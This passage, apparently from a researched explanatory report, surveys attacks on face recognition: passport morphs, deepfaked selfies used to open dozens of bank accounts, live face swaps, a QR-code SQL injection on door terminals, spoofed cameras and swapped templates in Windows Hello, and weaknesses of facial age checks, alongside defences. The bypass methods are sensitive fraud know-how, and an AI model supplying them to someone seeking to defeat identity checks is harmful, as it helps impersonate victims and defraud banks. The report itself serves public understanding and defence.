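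The detector's usefulness depends on how rare morphs are. If 100 of a million travellers carried one, the detector would catch 72 of them but also stop about 10,000 honest people, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be real. NIST's web page now ranks detectors at a stricter setting of 3 false alarms per 1,000 honest travellers. At that setting, the detector would stop about 3,000 honest people, but it would also catch fewer morphs. Ngan therefore suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards, which is sensible while nobody knows how many morphs there are.

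### NIST's advice to passport offices

Ngan and Grother wrote the 2025 guidance for agencies that must decide how to respond to an alarm. They advise a passport office to first estimate how many suspicious photographs its reviewers can handle in a day, then set the threshold so that false alarms stay below that number. Where morphs are more likely, the office can lower the threshold and hire more reviewers.

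When software flags an application photograph, the reviewer should look for visible traces of editing and check the file's metadata, which may name the editing program if the applicant was careless. For a renewal, the reviewer can also compare the new picture with every earlier photograph of the same person. If doubt remains, the office should refuse the application, keep the picture as evidence, and either request a new one from a source it trusts or have the applicant come in.

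Many passport offices already have software that searches all their past photographs for duplicates, and it can also expose morphs. If a woman renews her passport with a genuine picture, her old photographs should come back at the top of the list with very high scores. A morph should return them with somewhat lower scores, perhaps alongside photographs of a second person. In earlier tests, NIST found this method particularly promising for renewals, and the office doesn't need to buy a separate detector. However, the search cannot find a second contributor who has never applied to that office, and a foreign traveller who pays to share a passport may well never have applied there.

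Ngan and Grother recommend sending a traveller flagged at the border to a second inspection and taking a new, high-quality picture. This picture should closely match the one taken earlier that day. If the passport photograph scores far lower than usual even against the new picture, and the passport is only a few years old, ageing is unlikely to explain the low score. An officer can also compare moles, scars and the shape of the ears, which blending may soften or remove. Fingerprints are better evidence if the passport contains them, because officials usually collect them in person and blending the photograph doesn't change them.

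One suggestion in the guidance is hard to reconcile with Busch's paradox. A morph detector adds false alarms to those of the face matcher, so Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate operator might make the matcher slightly less strict to keep queues down. They acknowledge that more impostors may then get through. A looser matcher also accepts more morphs, which leaves more for the detector to catch. Only a trial at the gate could show whether adding the detector and loosening the matcher together improve security.

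### Taking the photograph out of the applicant's hands

The surest remedy is to keep morphs out of the application. Ngan and Grother favour having a trusted official take the picture in person, or having a vetted photographer take it and send it straight to the passport office. An unattended photo booth can also work if it encrypts the picture and doesn't allow anyone to upload a file. It also needs a liveness check, because an applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph.

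According to Busch, by 2023 Norway, Sweden and Hungary had moved to live enrolment, in which the office takes the applicant's photograph, while Finland was arranging for studios to sign their pictures digitally and submit them. A 2019 European regulation on identity cards says only that member states "could consider" live enrolment.

Germany took longer. The government first planned to have all passport photographs taken at the passport office, but photography shops, which stood to lose the business, objected strongly, and the final rules let them continue. Since 1 May 2025, apart from a short transition period, applicants have had to use a digital photograph, taken either at the office or by a registered photographer who sends it through a secure service. They can no longer bring their own print, which was all the Peng! activist had needed. The system now relies on photographers to be honest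 and keep their equipment secure, which is less risky than trusting every applicant. The rules do not protect banks that accept selfies from customers' own phones, and blended faces have been found there too.

It also doesn't affect passports already in circulation. A German passport for an adult of 24 or over lasts ten years, so one issued from a paper photograph in early 2025 remains valid until 2035. Busch likewise called live enrolment in general a good decision that would leave the problem unsolved for at least a decade. NIST also suggested that gates might skip morph detection for passports from countries with secure photo capture, but a gate that did this for Germany would have to check the date of issue as well as the country.

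## The ABN AMRO accounts: altered selfies in remote identity checks

Banks have received the same kind of blended picture as passport offices. In 2025, a man from Amsterdam opened 47 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the largest banks in the Netherlands. New customers could apply on their phones by sending a picture of an identity document and a selfie, and software compared the two faces. The man altered one picture or the other to make the faces match. The evidence is stronger than it is for the passports sold in Slovenia, because a court examined it and convicted him.

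### Documents from a false rental advert

The man posed as the landlord of an Amsterdam flat on Marktplaats, a Dutch site for private sales, and asked people who replied for a copy of their identity document. Landlords often ask for one, so the victims had little reason to refuse. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, a report from the March 2026 hearing, adds that some documents came from social media. The court could not establish how he got the rest, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*.

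The court found that he had altered the pictures in three ways. The last column of the table, which is not from the judgment, lists what might have exposed each alteration.

| Picture sent to the bank | How the man altered it | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Blended his own face with the face on the identity document | Traces of editing, or a check that the phone's camera had taken the picture |
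| Identity document | Pasted in another photograph of the victim, from social media or a data leak | The original photograph in the document's chip |
| Identity document | Blended his own face into the photograph on it | The original photograph in the document's chip |

Like a passport morph, a blend of two faces can match both people. But a passport morph has to get past an official and then match a traveller at border gates for years. A selfie sent to the bank had to match one photograph only once, and the man could alter either picture.

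### A woman's passport and a man's selfie

ABN AMRO began investigating in May 2025 after what prosecutors called an "internal signal". Someone had opened an account with a copy of a woman's passport and a selfie of a man, as Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports. According to iProov (2026), the man had blended the woman's eyes and mouth onto his own face, though not convincingly.

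Software could accept such a pair because a matcher produces a single similarity score, without necessarily checking whether one face looks male and the other female. NIST expects an alert official to notice most blends of a man and a woman, so it seems likely that nobody at the bank looked at the two pictures side by side before the account opened.

The bank went to the police, who arrested the man in December 2025. His phone held pictures of the identity documents of about half the victims the bank named, along with email addresses used to open the accounts. In a WhatsApp conversation, he had discussed how to open an account as somebody else, apply for credit cards and order phones. Police also found written instructions for getting past a commercial identity check, and he had asked a chatbot about the same subject. iProov adds that border police had found debit cards and PINs for several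 of the accounts in envelopes in his car.

### The defence and the verdict

At the March hearing, the man denied knowing anything about the deepfakes. He said he had taken pictures of himself at home for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of the hearing, *Yapay zeka kullanarak 46 sahte banka hesabı açtı*, adds that he said his screen went dark and the camera came on about ten times. He admitted making illegal transfers because he was short of money.

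He also told the court in a written statement that he had known of the crimes only since late September 2025. He said he had downloaded the files on his phone through Telegram after 28 September. The bank had found the mismatched passport in May, so files downloaded only that autumn would be weaker evidence that he had opened the earlier accounts.

The court had planned to give its verdict on 31 March 2026. Instead, it ordered prosecutors to find out when and how the data had reached the phone and gave them up to three months, according to Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*. The man stayed in custody.

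The Amsterdam district court convicted him on 17 June 2026. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026), a news aggregator's copy of a newspaper report, confirms the date. He received two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, as prosecutors had requested. The police and prosecutors had cited 46 accounts, but the court counted 47.

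The judges noted that the face shape, hairstyle and beard in the pictures matched the defendant's, and he did not deny being the person shown. This is compatible with his story that he had posed for the camera. But the backgrounds showed places where he had stayed in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, which fits poorly with a job done at home. The WhatsApp conversation is also hard to reconcile with his claim that he did not know what the pictures were for.

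He may not have worked alone. Police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere on 28 October 2026, and the court extended his detention by 30 days, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten*. Prosecutors call him a co-suspect and also suspect him of forging identity documents, handling stolen personal data and money laundering. They have not said that he is the person who supposedly controlled the first man's computer.

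The court also ordered the convicted man to pay the bank just over €13,000, about twice what prosecutors had requested in March and roughly €280 per account. That amount leaves out most of the harm, because criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to move their money. Those victims lost money, and the people whose names were on the accounts suffered identity fraud.

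### What the comparison proves

To open an account safely, a bank needs to know that:

1. the identity document is genuine and nobody has altered it;
2. the selfie shows a live person who was in front of the camera at the time;
3. the document and the selfie show the same person;
4. that person knows about the application and wants the account.

Comparing the document with the selfie tests only the third point, and it shows only that the two images have similar templates. The Dutch fraudster made the third point appear true by falsifying the first or the second. If his own defence had been true, the fourth point would have failed, because a man would have posed for the camera without knowing that he was applying to a bank.

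The comparison is weaker here than on a phone or at a border gate because the applicant supplies both pictures. A phone compares its user with a face enrolled earlier, which a thief cannot easily change. A bank that has never met its customer has no earlier picture to compare against, so it takes the reference picture from the applicant too. A stricter threshold does not solve this, since an applicant who controls both pictures can make them more alike.

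Reading the document's chip would give the bank a reference picture that the applicant cannot alter without invalidating the state's digital signature. It would also make the rental advert less useful to a fraudster, because a prospective tenant who emails a photograph of her passport does not send the chip's contents. However, a fraudster with a stolen passport could still present its genuine chip alongside a false selfie. In Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*, Victor Mendez of the company Verifyo argues for cryptographic signatures but warns that banks also need to detect injected images.

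When ABN AMRO introduced its selfie procedure, it asked applicants for a payment of €0.01 as well as the two pictures, according to Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie*. A payment from an account in the applicant's name would show that another bank had already accepted that person as a customer. Reports on the 2025 fraud mention only the document and the selfie, so it is unclear whether ABN AMRO still asked for the payment.

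In January 2025, four months before the fraud came to light, Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected a customer's privacy complaint about the selfie. The customer said that ABN AMRO had enough other ways to recognise him. The committee considered whether the bank had a legitimate interest in asking for the picture, which is a separate question from how well a selfie can establish someone's identity.

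### Was the camera bypassed?

Prosecutors said someone had "injected" false biometric data into a system. That could mean an attack like the one in Shanghai, where a false feed replaced the camera's, or that the man uploaded edited files through the bank's ordinary form. iProov acknowledges that public reports do not specify the method.

If the bank's app accepted any image file, the man did not need to bypass a camera, and the bank should first have required a picture taken in the app. If the app already required live capture, the bank also needed to check the camera feed.

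iProov blames the lack of "advanced liveness detection", which is the product it sells. Its diagnosis may be right, but the evidence is mixed. Prosecutors said that the fraud also involved false videos with altered facial features, and Sözcü describes the bank's check as a comparison with live camera footage. If those accounts are correct, the bank probably did ask for some movement, and the man got past that too. This might explain why he blended his own face into the pictures instead of simply sending photographs of his victims. A face swap built on his own moving face could turn or blink when asked, and a still photograph could not.

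### Thirty accounts in Hong Kong

Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025, a month before ABN AMRO found the mismatched passport. According to iProov, the group had 21 stolen Hong Kong identity cards and merged its members' faces onto the photographs. It applied for bank accounts 44 times and succeeded about 30 times. Police linked the accounts to money laundering and credit fraud.

About two thirds of the Hong Kong applications succeeded. If each involved a face check, at least that share passed it, and possibly more, since banks may have refused some of the others for reasons unrelated to the face. These figures come second-hand from a supplier and concern one group that police had already caught. The success rate in the Dutch case is unknown, because nobody has reported how many of the man's applications ABN AMRO refused.

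### A moment of lag in Spain

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in the Murcia region whom they accuse of impersonating 30 people in 38 attempts. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that his target was a company authorised to issue digital certificates, rather than a bank. People in Spain use these certificates to prove who they are online and to sign documents with legal effect. A fraudster who obtains one in another person's name can present it to many organisations without passing a face check at each.

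The company checked applicants by live video. Police say the man used a face swap, forged documents, and special lighting to imitate the documents' security features. Biometric Update reports he also injected the video in place of the camera feed. He allegedly had more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. The reports omit how many of his 38 attempts produced a certificate, and no court has yet tested the accusations.

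The face swap lagged briefly and exposed his real face to the company's camera, which gave him away. A live face swap has to find the face in each frame, replace it and pass the result on before the next frame is due. At 30 frames a second, that leaves about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If the software falls behind or loses track of the face, some frames may go through unchanged. Unexpected requests, such as the one to pass an object in front of the face, can make this more likely.

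A check that examined every frame for sudden changes of identity might catch such a lapse reliably. Without one, someone will notice the lapse only if it lasts long enough. According to Biometric Update, organisations without injection and deepfake detection often have to rely on this kind of luck.

Both the Dutch and the Spanish frauds were discovered because the attacker made a mistake. So, as with morphs, the known cases give little idea of how many others have succeeded.

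### Faces taken from phones and video calls

The Dutch fraudster used documents and photographs that people had sent or published. Other criminals have tried to get video, which is more useful against a liveness check.

In February 2024, the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, a trojan (malicious software disguised as a useful app) for Android phones and iPhones. It posed as a government service, mainly to people in Thailand, and asked them to record a video of their face and photograph their identity document. The criminals got the victim's face from this video, not from the face data that an iPhone stores for Face ID. The trojan could also intercept text messages, which banks use to send login codes.

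Group-IB could establish from the app's code what the app collected, but not what the criminals did with the recordings. It inferred that they used face-swapping software to turn the videos into deepfakes and get into the victims' bank accounts. The inference is reasonable, since a face video, an identity document and login codes are what such a theft would require.

In April 2024, De Telegraaf's *Alarm om nieuwe criminele truc met deepfake* (2024) also warned that hackers were copying faces to empty bank accounts. Ot van Daalen, a lawyer and researcher at the Institute for Information Law, told the newspaper that he had not seen this before but it was to be expected. A Dutch member of parliament then asked how the finance minister was protecting account holders. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024) records the minister's reply of 24 May 2024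 that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. This was true, but the method did not depend on anything specific to the country where it happened, and ABN AMRO found its own case a year later.

In June 2026, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a government body, issued an advisory about a way to obtain a face video without infecting a phone, according to ETV Bharat's *AI-Generated Deepfake Being Used To Bypass KYC, Facial Authentication* (2026). Fraudsters approach people through job portals, dating sites, social media or phone calls, persuade them to join a video call, and secretly record them blinking, speaking, turning their head and looking at the screen. The fraudsters can then use AI tools to build a moving copy of the victim's face, and sometimes of the voice.

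Many liveness checks require these movements. The advisory describes how such copies "may" be used and, as reported, gives no figures for cases or losses. It is therefore better evidence that officials take the method seriously than of how often it succeeds.

The centre advised people to be wary of unsolicited video calls and to lock their biometric records where a service allows it. It also told them to contact their phone company if they suddenly lose their mobile signal, because a criminal may have moved their number to another SIM card. This advice is sensible, but it cannot protect someone whose face and identity document are already in circulation. The centre also advised banks to add deepfake detection when they enrol new customers, which puts more of the work of prevention where the fraud takes place.

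Biometric Update reports that Interpol recommends biometric checks in Africa for everyone who registers a SIM card or opens a financial account, and deepfake detection equipment for national cybercrime units. The checks would make it harder to register hundreds of phone lines under stolen names, as the Spanish suspect allegedly did. But if phone companies check customers by comparing a document with a selfie, he could try to pass with the same altered faces, and the police equipment would help only after someone had reported the fraud.

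## Door terminals and laptops: flaws in the system around the recogniser

The Amsterdam fraudster altered pictures so that a bank's software would match them. Someone who wants to open an office door or log in to a colleague's laptop may not have to fool the recognition model, because these devices also rely on programs that read passes, store user records, exchange messages with a server and release the lock. A mistake in any of these programs can let a stranger in even if the recogniser works correctly.

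### A code held up to the camera

In 2024, the security company Kaspersky published an analysis of a door terminal made by ZKTeco, one of the world's largest suppliers of biometric access control hardware. Offices, hospitals, and nuclear and chemical plants use such terminals. This one accepts a face, a password, an electronic pass or a QR code. In Kaspersky's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, testers held up a QR code containing a fragment of a database command, and the terminal accepted them as a valid user.

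This kind of attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, a common language for querying databases. To check a QR code, the terminal inserts the code's text into a query, which in plain English might be "find the user whose code is ___". A genuine code fills the blank with a number. If an attacker fills it with a number followed by "or anyone at all", the query's meaning changes and the database returns a user. The usual remedy is to send the fixed query and the outside text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

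The camera could be used to enter commands because ZKTeco also made it read QR codes. The recognition model turns a picture of a face into a template, and no other program treats the picture's contents as instructions. But a decoder turns a picture of a QR code into text, which then goes into a database query. A programmer who would never trust text typed by a stranger may forget that a QR code can also contain a stranger's text. The laboratory tests of liveness detection described earlier would not find this flaw, since they use false faces.

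The terminal accepted at most 20 bytes of text (about 20 characters) from a QR code. That was enough to change the query, but not to fit the longer commands needed to copy data out of the database. Accounts differ on whom the attacker can impersonate. According to GCVE's *CVE-2023-3938*, a record in a public catalogue of software flaws, the attacker can impersonate any user in the terminal's database. Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal* mentions only the most recent legitimate user. The difference matters if some users are allowed to open more doors than others.

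### The other flaws in the terminal

Kaspersky counted 24 flaws of five types.

| Type of flaw | Number | What it can allow an attacker to do |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 6 | Change the meaning of a database query |
| Buffer overflow | 7 | Run a program of his own by sending more data than the terminal has room for |
| Command injection | 5 | Give commands to the terminal's operating system |
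| File writing | 4 | Add or replace files |
| File reading | 2 | Copy files |

There were fewer separate mistakes than the total suggests, because many of the flaws came from a single error in a shared piece of database software. But one flaw could be enough to take over the terminal, since all its services ran with the highest privileges. Most of the flaws were in the software that handled network messages. That software required no password until an administrator set one, and the password could only be a number of up to six digits, so a computer would have only a million possibilities to try.

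Kaspersky tested a terminal straight out of the box, so a carefully installed one might be less exposed. But a better network password would not have stopped the QR code attack, because the terminal reads the code through its camera. Someone who took over the terminal could also add a user, or download the photographs of enrolled users and show them to the camera.

Kaspersky told ZKTeco about the flaws before publishing them. It advises customers to install the patch, put the terminals on a separate network, use strong administrator passwords and avoid the QR code function where they can. Kaspersky describes only its own tests and does not mention criminals using the flaws. An intruder who got in with a QR code would probably appear in the entry log as an ordinary user, so an employer might not notice.

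### Trust between terminal and server

Older systems send every picture from the door to a central service for matching. Many newer terminals match faces themselves and use a server mainly to share user records between doors. The server therefore has to verify that each message comes from one of its terminals. *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* describes how the security company Trend Micro tested four devices on an isolated network in 2020 and found that the origin of a message was often easy to fake.

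One of the four was an earlier ZKTeco model. Its server identified it by a token, a secret value the two had shared since they were first connected. The terminal sent the token in every message without encryption, so anyone who could observe the network traffic could copy it and pose as the terminal. A copied token still worked two weeks later. The testers used it to register a new user with a photograph and to make a user an administrator. The server then distributed such changes to all its terminals, so an attacker who had copied one terminal's token could get through every connected door.

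The customer-hosted version of the Megvii Koala server identified a terminal by its network hardware address. This address is a poor substitute for a password because others on the network can see it, and it is sometimes printed on the back of the device. The testers posed as the terminal and sent the server a photograph of a registered user, with an instruction to skip the liveness check. The server matched the photograph and replied that the door could open, although nobody was standing in front of it. The mistake was to let the sender of the picture control whether the server checked for a live person. Some of the Android kits in Wang and colleagues' study had a similar flaw, because the phone controlled whether the check ran.

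On the third device, made by Telpo, an attacker needed only the serial number on the back to get the administrator password from the maker's cloud service. The same password worked on every terminal in the customer's account. With it, an attacker could add users or turn off liveness detection, which could make it easier to get in with a photograph. The testers could extract users' details and face pictures from the network traffic of the fourth device, made by Hikvision, but they did not report opening a door with it.

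An attacker would need to get onto the network or see the back of a terminal, as an employee, a cleaner or a visiting technician might. Trend Micro reports no criminal use of these flaws. It advises customers to isolate terminals and servers from outsiders and allow connections only from approved devices. These measures make the attacks harder, but only the manufacturers can replace a weak method of identifying a terminal.

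### Adding a face to the database

In August 2019, the researchers Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, working with the privacy website vpnMentor, found a BioStar 2 database open to the internet, so no attack was needed to read it. BioStar 2 is a web-based system from the South Korean company Suprema that controls entry to buildings. Biometric Update's *Millions of unencrypted biometric fingerprint and face records exposed to web* reports that 27.8 million records, or 23 gigabytes of data, were exposed. These included over a million fingerprint records, an unstated number of face records, and unencrypted usernames and passwords. The records also covered people's movements in and out of secure areas, so the total is a poor guide to how many people were affected.

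The exposed passwords also put control of the system at risk. "We were able to find plain-text passwords of administrator accounts," Rotem said, according to HotHardware's *Massive Suprema Biostar 2 Security Flaw Leaks Biometric Data*. 7wData's *28M Records Exposed in Biometric Security Data Breach*, a reprint of an E-Commerce Times article, reports that the access would have let criminals change security settings across a network and create new accounts with faces and fingerprints.

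Such a change defeats even a perfect matcher, because recognition at a door involves two steps. First, the matcher looks for a stored template that matches the face at the camera. The software then looks up whose record the template is in and which doors that person may open. Suppose an employee's template is (1, 2, 2) and an intruder's is (2, −2, 1). These toy templates have a similarity of 0, so the matcher will not confuse the two people. But if the intruder replaces the template in the employee's record with his own, the comparison at the door becomes

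cos((2, −2, 1), (2, −2, 1)) = 1

and the door opens. A matcher with a false match rate of zero would give the same result, because both templates really do come from the same person. The intruder also passes the liveness check, as he is alive and in front of the camera. The only thing wrong is the record, which links his face to her name, and the entry log will show that she came in.

An intruder can also create a new user with his own face and name. The record then identifies him correctly, and only his permission to enter is false. Supervised enrolment, which the IBM researchers recommended, doesn't help if somebody can change the records afterwards.

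The vpnMentor team found the database on 5 August and contacted Suprema on 7 August, and the leak was closed on 13 August. Suprema said it had taken steps to address the issue, according to Identity Week's *Firm claims data breach in biometric security platform*. The reports describe what criminals could have done with the data, but don't establish whether any criminal found it first. Closing the database would not remove any user an intruder had already added, so customers would also have had to check their user lists.

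### A substitute camera on a laptop

Windows Hello lets people log in to a Windows computer with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face. In 2017, testers from the company SySS got past its face recognition with a paper printout, and Microsoft later strengthened its checks for false faces. In 2021, Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk found a way to replace the camera instead.

Windows Hello recognises faces with an infrared camera. Tsarfati built a USB device that identified itself as a suitable camera and sent the computer an infrared image of the owner. Windows accepted the device because it relied on the device's description of itself, which the USB standard provides no way to verify. The Record's *Windows Hello bypassed using infrared image* (2021) reports that Windows also checked infrared pictures less strictly than colour ones, so a still image was enough. The attack resembles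 the replaced camera feed in Shanghai, except that it was carried out on someone else's computer rather than the attacker's own phone.

A USB keyboard also identifies itself to the computer, but a fake one does not let a thief log in. Biometric Update's *CyberArk Labs tests biometric presentation attacks against Windows Hello* (2021) quotes CyberArk's explanation that only the person typing knows what they will type, whereas what a camera sees is not secret. A computer can therefore accept a PIN from an unknown keyboard more safely than a face from an unknown camera.

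According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the attacker needed physical possession of the computer, a custom-built USB device and an infrared image of the owner, who had to be already enrolled in face log-in. People seldom publish infrared pictures of themselves, but Security Affairs' *Windows Hello bypass* points out that an attacker could take one while walking past the owner or by hiding a camera in a lift. Tsarfati (2023), in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery*, had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

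Microsoft released a security update on 13 July 2021, and administrators can now restrict the use of external cameras. Tsarfati agreed that this left fewer opportunities for the attack but said it was still possible, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved*. His conference slides that summer, *Bypassing Windows Hello for Business and Pleasure* (Tsarfati, 2021), listed manipulating the biometric database as a next step, and two German researchers did this four years later.

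### Swapping the owners of two faces

Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German security company ERNW studied Windows Hello for Business, the version that lets employees log in to their company's network. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) funded the work. ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) explains that a successful face match authorises the computer to use a cryptographic key protected by a security chip, and that this key, rather than the face, proves the employee's identity to the network. An attacker who can make Windows accept the wrong face therefore does not have to steal the key.

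The computer stores each template with an identifier for the account it belongs to. The researchers enrolled two people on one computer and swapped their identifiers. Each person's face then opened the other's account. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, the researchers presented a version they call Faceplant. The attacker enrols his own face on any Windows computer, copies the template, and puts it into the victim's record on the target computer. He can then log in to the company network as the victim by looking at the camera.

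Windows encrypts the templates and keeps a checksum, which is calculated from the rest of the database and should reveal any change to it. But everything needed to decrypt the database is on the same computer, because Windows has to read the templates before the user has proved who they are. An attacker with administrator rights can therefore decrypt the database, change it and calculate a new checksum. ERNW argues that using the security chip to encrypt the templates would not help much, since Windows would still have to open them without a secret from the user.

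A PIN avoids this problem because it supplies something the computer does not already hold. A face cannot easily serve as a key in the same way, because templates vary from picture to picture and a cryptographic key has to be exact. Researchers are working on ways to derive a stable key from a biometric, but ERNW says using one would require a massive overhaul of the system.

Both versions of the attack require administrator rights on the computer, and the victim must already have enrolled their face. Someone with those rights can do a great deal of damage anyway. In 2024, Dirk-jan Mollema and Ceri Coburn showed that a local administrator could use any enrolled person's credentials to log in as them, without changing a template. The 2025 work therefore adds less new danger than the phrase "face swap" suggests. Still, an administrator of one computer can use the attack to access the network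 as a colleague, and can also decrypt that colleague's biometric data. ERNW describes demonstrations and reports no criminal use.

### Microsoft's response and the German advice

ERNW told Microsoft about the flaw but expected it to leave the standard design unchanged, as it had with similar problems. According to TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw*, Microsoft responded that the attack requires administrator access and that its optional Enhanced Sign-in Security protects against it. This mode moves sensitive biometric processing into an isolated part of the computer that an ordinary administrator cannot alter. Microsoft's answer is reasonable for companies whose computers support the mode, but the mode needs compatible sensors, and very few fully support it, according to the BSI, as cited in Fame Systems' *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026). In August 2026, Huculak's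 *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security?* reported that Microsoft had extended the mode to external fingerprint readers.

The BSI published ERNW's full analysis, about 170 pages long, in July 2026. It recommends turning on the enhanced mode and enrolling only one person per computer, as ap Verlag's *Projekt »Windows seziert«* reports. Enrolling only one person stops an attacker from simply swapping two enrolled users' templates, but not from planting a template made elsewhere. The BSI considers a long PIN safer in some respects than a face when the enhanced mode is off, if the security chip limits the number of guesses.

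The analysis also found that a poor enrolment can weaken the matcher without anyone tampering with the database. According to Biometric Update's *BSI analysis exposes limits of Windows Hello biometrics*, one person enrolled while wearing a scarf, glasses and a hood, and another person wearing the same things could then log in. The researchers could not repeat the result after the first person enrolled again with their face uncovered. They also enrolled a mask and logged in with a different mask of the same face. They tested a 2021 edition of Windows 10, so newer versions may behave differently.

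Microsoft fixed another tampering flaw in Windows Hello in August 2026. Someone with a non-administrator account on the computer could have used it to change protected system data. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-61928 Windows Hello Tampering Vulnerability* lists the flaw as not exploited, but does not specify whether the protected data included face records.

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence* announced that users would have to enter their PIN after a restart before using face log-in, and that new logs would record how each computer was unlocked. An attacker who had planted his own face template would then need the victim's PIN after a restart, but not for later unlocks. The logs may help investigators reconstruct an attack, but they would presumably record the attacker's log-in as an ordinary face log-in by the victim.

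## Age checks: children, game characters and forged results

Facial recognition at an office door compares a visitor's face with those of enrolled people, so an intruder has to pass as one of them. Facial age estimation only judges how old a face looks. A fourteen-year-old can therefore enter an adult website with any face that looks old enough, such as his own with make-up, his uncle's, or one that belongs to no real person.

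Passing an age check takes much less work than impersonating a particular person. The man who opened accounts at ABN AMRO needed a document and a photograph for each victim, but someone who wants to pass an age check needs no victim. Each success is also worth little, so the typical attacker is an amateur, such as a curious child or an adult who is entitled to enter but does not want to show a company his face. A service that deletes every picture after the check, as suppliers often promise, cannot detect that the same face has opened a hundred accounts.

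### From a face to an age

In *Explaining facial age estimation*, Rijo (2026) describes a model that estimates a person's age after the usual face detection and liveness check. The model is trained on pictures of people of known age, and a policy turns its estimate into a decision.

Some models produce a number of years directly. Others assign a probability to each age or age group, and the software takes the weighted average:

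estimated age = Σ (age × probability of that age)

Suppose a model gives a boy a 50% chance of being 15, a 30% chance of being 18 and a 20% chance of being 25. Its estimate is the weighted average of those ages, 7.5 + 5.4 + 5 = 17.9. If a shadow on his lip leads the model to shift 20 percentage points from 15 to 25, the estimate rises to 19.9.

Two people born on the same day can look several years apart, so even a very good model will misjudge some ages. In 2014, NIST found that the best program came within five years of a person's true age for 67% of pictures. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a newer NIST report that has been updated several times, shows that the best average error on the same set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years to 3.1. In the August 2025 update, the best algorithm was off by an average of 1.9 years for people aged 18 to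 24 in American arrest photographs, and by 2.4 years in webcam pictures taken at the border. Many other algorithms were off by three to five years.

The average error is a poor measure of how well an age check works, because it counts guesses that are too low the same as guesses that are too high, and only the high ones let children in.

### The margin above the legal age

If a site for over-18s accepted everyone estimated to be 18 or older, errors of two or three years would let in many 16- and 17-year-olds. Sites therefore set a "challenge age" above the legal one, commonly 25 for a limit of 18. Anyone estimated to be under 25 has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document or a credit card.

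The table gives results for four of the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 update, using NIST's labels. The photographs came from immigration offices. The figures for teenagers are averages across both sexes and six regions of birth.

| Algorithm | Aged 14, accepted at 25 | Aged 17, accepted at 25 | Aged 17, accepted at 28 | Adults sent to another check at 25 | Adults sent to another check at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
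| idemia-001 | 0.1% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 13.0% | 19.0% |
| cognitec-000 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| daon-000 | 3.1% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 12.1% | 18.5% |
| hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

The choice of supplier matters because, at the same challenge age, one algorithm accepts about 1 in 40 of the 17-year-olds and another accepts more than half.

The reassuring figures in the columns for adults depend on Hanaoka and colleagues' decision to give equal weight to each of the 54 ages from 18 to 71. With a challenge age of 25, even a perfect estimator would send everyone aged 18 to 24 to another check, which is seven of the 54 ages, or 13%. The margin itself therefore accounts for most of the inconvenience, and nearly all of that inconvenience falls on young adults. On a site whose adult users are mainly students, most of those adults would have to produce a document or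 a card.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers newer NIST results, dated 15 May 2026. At a challenge age of 25, an algorithm from the German company Dermalog wrongly accepted the smallest share of under-age people, 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. The article does not specify the ages behind that figure. It is close to the 1.9% that the best algorithm of August 2025 reached for 17-year-olds, so the leading algorithms may have improved only slightly since.

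Averages again hide differences between groups. One algorithm from Yoti, a British supplier of age checks, accepted 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25, but only 0.8% of boys. Another company's algorithm accepted 6% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. A teenager in a group that the software often mistakes for adults could pass without knowing about these differences.

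All these rates describe people who were not trying to look older. NIST's tests leave out disguises, cosmetics and false faces, as well as sessions in which somebody can present their face again after a refusal. Repeated attempts can matter a good deal. According to Rijo, when NIST ran age estimators on years of daily self-portraits, even the steadiest estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. Suppose a 17-year-old's estimates average 22, with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a bell curve. One attempt has about a 7% chance of reaching 25. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have a chance of

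1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 50%

Pictures taken within a few minutes of each other will vary less than that, but the user can change the lighting or his expression on purpose. A limit on attempts is therefore as important to the check as the challenge age.

### A game character in front of the camera

In July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act began requiring services that may carry adult content to verify their users' ages. Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, used a company called k-ID for these checks. Users could submit an identity document or record a video selfie, from which software estimated their age.

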